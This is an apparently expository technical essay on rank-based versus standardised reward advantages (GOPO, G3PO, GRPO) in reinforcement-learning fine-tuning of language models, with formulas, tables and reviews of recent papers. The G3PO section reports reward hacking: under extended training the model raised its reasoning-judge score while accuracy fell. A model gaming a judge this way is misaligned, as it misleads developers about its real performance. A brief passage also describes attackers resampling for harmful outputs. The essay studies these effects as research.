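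Erasing scale makes more sense when the differences in scale come from how developers defined the rewards. In *OpenVLThinkerV2*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train one model on many visual tasks. Some tasks give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, while others give a continuous reward for how closely a box on an image matches the right area. Without standardisation, tasks with more variable rewards dominate training. Hu and colleagues therefore replace the rewards for each task with normal scores.

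This doesn't give every task the same variance when many rewards tie, although they say it does. They average the normal scores of tied responses, so the advantages have a variance of 0.34 if one of eight answers is correct and 0.59 if four are. Their model beat one trained with ordinary GRPO by 0.8 to 5 percentage points on all nine benchmarks for which they compare the two in detail. But they also rewarded suitable response lengths and controlled how varied the model's outputs were, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of normal scores.

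Standardising can also magnify meaningless differences. When a reward model gives every response almost the same score, small errors in the scores determine the advantages. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, found a related problem in machine translation. Language models that judged translations one at a time often gave identical top scores to translations of different quality, which left GRPO with nothing to learn from. Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro all the candidates together raised its ranking accuracy from 56.2% to 70.1%. GOPO would also benefit from this improvement, since it depends entirely on the ranking.

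Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, change the reward model's training instead. They train a small language model to imitate a larger one, using a critic that learns to score the larger model's response above the smaller model's. They prove that, for a given average score, the critic's Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when all the smaller model's responses get the same score. In about 8.5% of groups, the spread of scores was less than 15% of the overall spread. When they added a penalty that pulls the sorted scores towards normal scores, the share of such groups fell below 2%, and those that remained all consisted of eight identical responses.

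They chose normal scores because equally spaced scores seemed too rigid and distributions with heavier tails put too much emphasis on the extremes. They then raise the standardised scores to a power above 1, keeping their signs, before calculating advantages. With a power of 2, for example, a score of 1.5 becomes 2.25 and 0.5 becomes 0.25. Both choices are meant to make training stable and fast, so the resulting gaps don't estimate how much better one response is than another.

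### Percentiles of a fixed policy

The effect of each spacing is easier to see when the opponent stays the same. Let $F$ now be the share of the starting model's responses that a response beats, the same percentile that Matrenok and colleagues use as a reward. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, call this the calibrated reward. Any increasing transformation of the original rewards leaves it unchanged. If a developer converts $F$ into a score $T(F)$, the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty becomes

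$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{T(F(y))/\beta}$$

With $T(F)=F$, which means equal steps, this policy achieves the best possible trade-off between win rate over the starting model and KL divergence from it.

With $T(F)=\log F$, training reproduces best-of-n sampling from the starting model, the method that Sun and colleagues used with $n=500$. For a particular response to come out on top, one of the $n$ draws must produce it and the other $n-1$ must score lower. If rewards never tie, its probability is therefore

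$$n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,F(y)^{n-1}$$

The log transform gives the same policy when $\beta=1/(n-1)$, because $e^{(n-1)\log F}=F^{n-1}$. Best-of-4 corresponds to a $\beta$ of 1/3.

For a fair comparison, the next table uses a separate $\beta$ for each transform, chosen so that every policy has a KL divergence of 0.64 from the starting model, the same as best-of-4. The first column of figures compares the value of moving from the 90th percentile to the 99th with the value of moving from the 50th to the 90th. The last two columns show how often the trained policy gives responses from the top 1% and bottom 10% of the starting model's range.

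| Score for percentile $F$ | Value of 90th to 99th, relative to 50th to 90th | Win rate over starting model | Top 1% | Bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\log F$ (best-of-4) | 0.16 | 80.0% | 3.9% | 0.01% |
| Equal steps | 0.23 | 80.4% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| Normal scores | 0.82 | 78.7% | 11.5% | 0.8% |
| Exponential scores | 1.43 | 72.1% | 16.9% | 4.0% |

Best-of-4 comes within half a point of the highest possible win rate and almost never produces a response from the bottom tenth. Normal scores lower the win rate by less than two points and produce more than twice as many responses from the top 1%. If quality were normally distributed, training with normal scores would raise average quality by 1.13 standard deviations and leave its spread unchanged. Exponential scores produce even more excellent responses, but also many more poor ones.

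We can't tell from the ranking alone which of these policies is best. Normal or exponential scores may be worth the extra failures if a response in the top 1% is a breakthrough, but best-of-4 looks much better if the bottom tenth contains lethal advice.

Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for normal scores. Matching percentiles changes a set of continuous rewards less, in average squared change, than any other way of turning them into a normal distribution. But the same is true for a uniform or exponential distribution, so the result doesn't favour the normal curve.

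GOPO's equal steps behave differently because its opponent improves along with the policy. At the start of training, responses at the 90th and 99th percentiles of the starting model differ by 0.36 in expected advantage. Later, more of the policy's own responses fall between them, and the difference grows. With a KL penalty, training would settle where

$$\pi(y)\propto\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1-k\,u(y)},\qquad k=1-e^{-4/\beta}$$

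if it could adjust every response separately. Here $u$ is the response's percentile among the starting model's responses. This is the same policy that a fixed score of $-\log(1-ku)$ would give with $\beta=1$, and as the penalty weakens, that score approaches the exponential one.

At the KL divergence used in the table, GOPO's policy would beat the starting model 77.5% of the time. It would produce a top-1% response 11.7% of the time and a bottom-10% response 2.5% of the time. Moving from the 90th percentile to the 99th would be worth about as much as moving from the 50th to the 90th, instead of 0.23 times as much. So equal steps between ranks lead to different policies depending on whose responses the developer ranks.

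The choice also affects how often the policy gives a disastrous response. In the earlier example with rewards of −10, 0 and 1, suppose two policies both reach a KL divergence of 0.087 from the original. The one that maximises mean reward gives the disastrous response 0.6% of the time, while the one that maximises the win rate over the original gives it 3.7% of the time. The second policy has a higher win rate (58.5% against 56.1%) but a lower mean reward (−0.15 against 0.08).

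### Matching the spacing to how people use the model

Balashankar and colleagues give one good reason to choose a particular spacing. A company might generate four responses and show users only the best, in which case one excellent response among four is more useful than four decent ones. An attacker might ask for harmful content several times and keep the most harmful result, so a safety team should care most about the worst responses.

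For each case, they derive the scores that maximise the win rate after this selection. An exponential function of $F$ is close to the best choice. For best-of-4 they use $e^{10F}$, so moving from the 90th percentile to the 99th is worth 1.5 times as much as moving from the 50th to the 90th. Against an attacker who keeps the worst of four, they use $-e^{-10F}$, so moving from the bottom to the 10th percentile is worth 148 times as much as moving from the 50th to the 60th.

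They tested this on a version of Google's PaLM 2, with a larger PaLM 2 model as the judge. To estimate $F$, they compared each response with 100 samples from the starting model. The exponential scores raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summarisation over the best alternative method. The scores designed for attacks improved the worst-of-4 win rate on harmlessness by up to 5%. How people will use the model therefore provides an outside reason for the spacing between scores, as market prices would in Moffat's example of search results. But the scores still depend only on order, so a slightly rude response and a lethal one get the same score if each is the worst available.

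Balashankar and colleagues also describe ordinary reward models as miscalibrated. They scored 100 responses to each of 10 prompts and found that the scores didn't rise linearly with rank. But a perfectly accurate reward model would give the same result whenever quality wasn't uniformly distributed, so this isn't evidence that the gaps between scores are wrong.

When they trained directly on $F$ for the ordinary win rate, their method did about as well as GRPO at a given KL divergence. This helps in judging GOPO because it suggests that standardised rewards can already produce win rates close to those of a method designed to maximise win rate.

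### What GOPO's experiments found

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 language models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarising Reddit posts, chatting and following precise instructions. They used a group of eight responses for each prompt. GPT-5 compared outputs from GOPO and GRPO policies trained for the same number of steps. It chose a winner on each of five criteria, including helpfulness and correctness, and the majority decided the result.

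GOPO's win rates were mostly between 50% and 60%. For the largest model, they averaged 57% on summaries (ranging from 52% to 61%) and 53% on chat (46% to 59%). GOPO also reached GRPO's best reward on new prompts in roughly half the training steps. On instruction-following, where a program can check whether a response obeys the instructions, it reached higher scores at earlier checkpoints.

GOPO achieved a higher mean reward than GRPO throughout training, even though its formula isn't designed to maximize mean reward. This may be because ranks filter out errors in the gaps between the reward model's scores, or because GOPO moves the policy further at each step.

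GOPO's advantages are larger than GRPO's. The average squared advantage is 1 under GRPO and $4(G+1)/\big(3(G-1)\big)$ under GOPO, which is 1.71 when the group size $G$ is 8. Choi and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the variance of the noise in each update is proportional to the average squared advantage. Multiplying all of GRPO's advantages by 1.31, the square root of 1.71, would therefore produce as much noise as GOPO does, and would also make the useful part of each update larger.

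Choi and colleagues report one learning rate and no adjustment for this difference. Some optimisers rescale updates automatically, which would cancel much of the difference. Even so, advantages 1.31 times as large weaken the KL penalty as much as dividing $\beta$ by 1.31. Choi and colleagues show that KL divergence rises faster under GOPO and attribute this to its larger updates.

For the larger models, they stopped training when GOPO's policy reached a set KL divergence and compared it with GRPO's policy at the same step. This comparison isn't fair, because GRPO's policy had probably moved less by then. A fairer test would compare the two at equal divergence, or scale GOPO's ranks to run from 1.53 to −1.53, which would make its average squared advantage equal to GRPO's.

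One of their results suggests that faster training explains a good part of GOPO's gain. They compared GOPO's policy at the point where its reward matched GRPO's best with GRPO's final policy. GOPO won 50% to 53% of the time, so the two were about equally good at equal reward. Reaching that point sooner is still useful, but a developer might get some of the same benefit by raising GRPO's learning rate or lowering $\beta$.

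Win rates would also miss the main risk of training on ranks. A policy that usually gives slightly better responses but occasionally gives a disastrous one can do well in GPT-5's comparisons, as it does in the example with a reward of −10. Testing for that risk would require measuring how bad the worst responses are.

### When ranks made jokes worse

*HumorGen* reports a case where ranks did worse than standardised scores. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 24 jokes per prompt, using ratings from another language model that compared the jokes in pairs. Replacing the standardised ratings with equally spaced values based on rank lowered the trained model's Elo-style rating from 1,093.5 to 955.2, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. With that difference, the rank-trained model would win about 31% of comparisons with the model trained on standardised ratings.

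This is evidence against equal steps, but it isn't a clean test of GOPO. The model learned from a fixed set of jokes instead of writing new ones during training, and it imitated all 24, each with a positive weight proportional to $e^A$. The paper's explanation, that equal steps penalised good jokes and rewarded bad ones, can therefore only mean that equal steps gave them smaller or larger positive weights.

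The equal steps, from 1 to −1, also reduced the standard deviation of the advantages from 1 to 0.60. The best joke had only 7.4 times the weight of the worst, compared with 28 times if the steps had been stretched to a standard deviation of 1. The ranked version therefore imitated poor jokes more than it would have with a matching spread, which may explain some of the damage. GOPO had the opposite problem, because its ranks made the advantages larger.

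### Putting correctness before preference

*G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) uses ranks to combine two kinds of reward. For a maths problem, a program checks whether the final answer is correct, and a separate model scores the reasoning. G3PO ranks correct responses above incorrect ones, then uses the reasoning score to order those within each set. Exact ties share their average rank, and GOPO's formula turns the ranks into advantages.

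The paper also compares GOPO with GRPO a second time, using the same reward for both. When the reward was the reasoning score, GRPO averaged 36.4% on seven maths benchmarks and GOPO averaged 37.1%. When the reward was the check on the answer, GRPO averaged 37.4% and GOPO averaged 36.0%. Each result comes from one training run, so differences this small could be due to chance, but they fit the idea that ranks help more when the gaps between rewards are unreliable.

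G3PO did much better, at 42.1%. GRPO with a weighted sum of the two rewards reached 39.5% at best, so using both rewards can't explain the whole gain. On medical questions, G3PO averaged 65.2%, against 62.7% for GRPO trained on correctness and response format. G3PO also ended its maths training closer to the starting model than GRPO did, with a KL divergence of 0.016 against 0.018, so moving further from that model doesn't explain its lead in maths.

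GOPO's updates were somewhat larger than GRPO's but steadier. Their median size was 0.27, compared with 0.22 for GRPO, and none was more than twice the median. GRPO's updates exceeded twice their median on 7% of steps, and one was nearly five times the median. This steadiness is probably the clearest practical benefit of limiting advantages to between −2 and 2.

Pronesti and colleagues also trained for three times as long to see whether the model would learn to score higher with the reasoning judge without solving more problems. Under GRPO with the two rewards added together, the average reasoning score rose from 0.65 to 0.91 while accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points. Under G3PO, the score rose from 0.64 to 0.77 and accuracy fell by 0.5 points. The ranking limited the harm because a high reasoning score can't rank a wrong answer above a correct one in the same group.

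But ranking by correctness first doesn't widen the gap between correct and wrong answers. If one of eight answers is correct, it gets an advantage of 2, and the wrong answer with the best reasoning score gets 1.43. Two more wrong answers get positive advantages, so training encourages three wrong answers along with the correct one. If seven are correct, three of them get negative advantages. If all eight are wrong, GRPO with only the correctness check learns nothing from the group, while G3PO encourages the four with the highest reasoning scores. A developer who thinks correctness matters ten times as much as good reasoning would have to put that into the scores, for example by leaving a wider gap between the last correct answer and the first wrong one.
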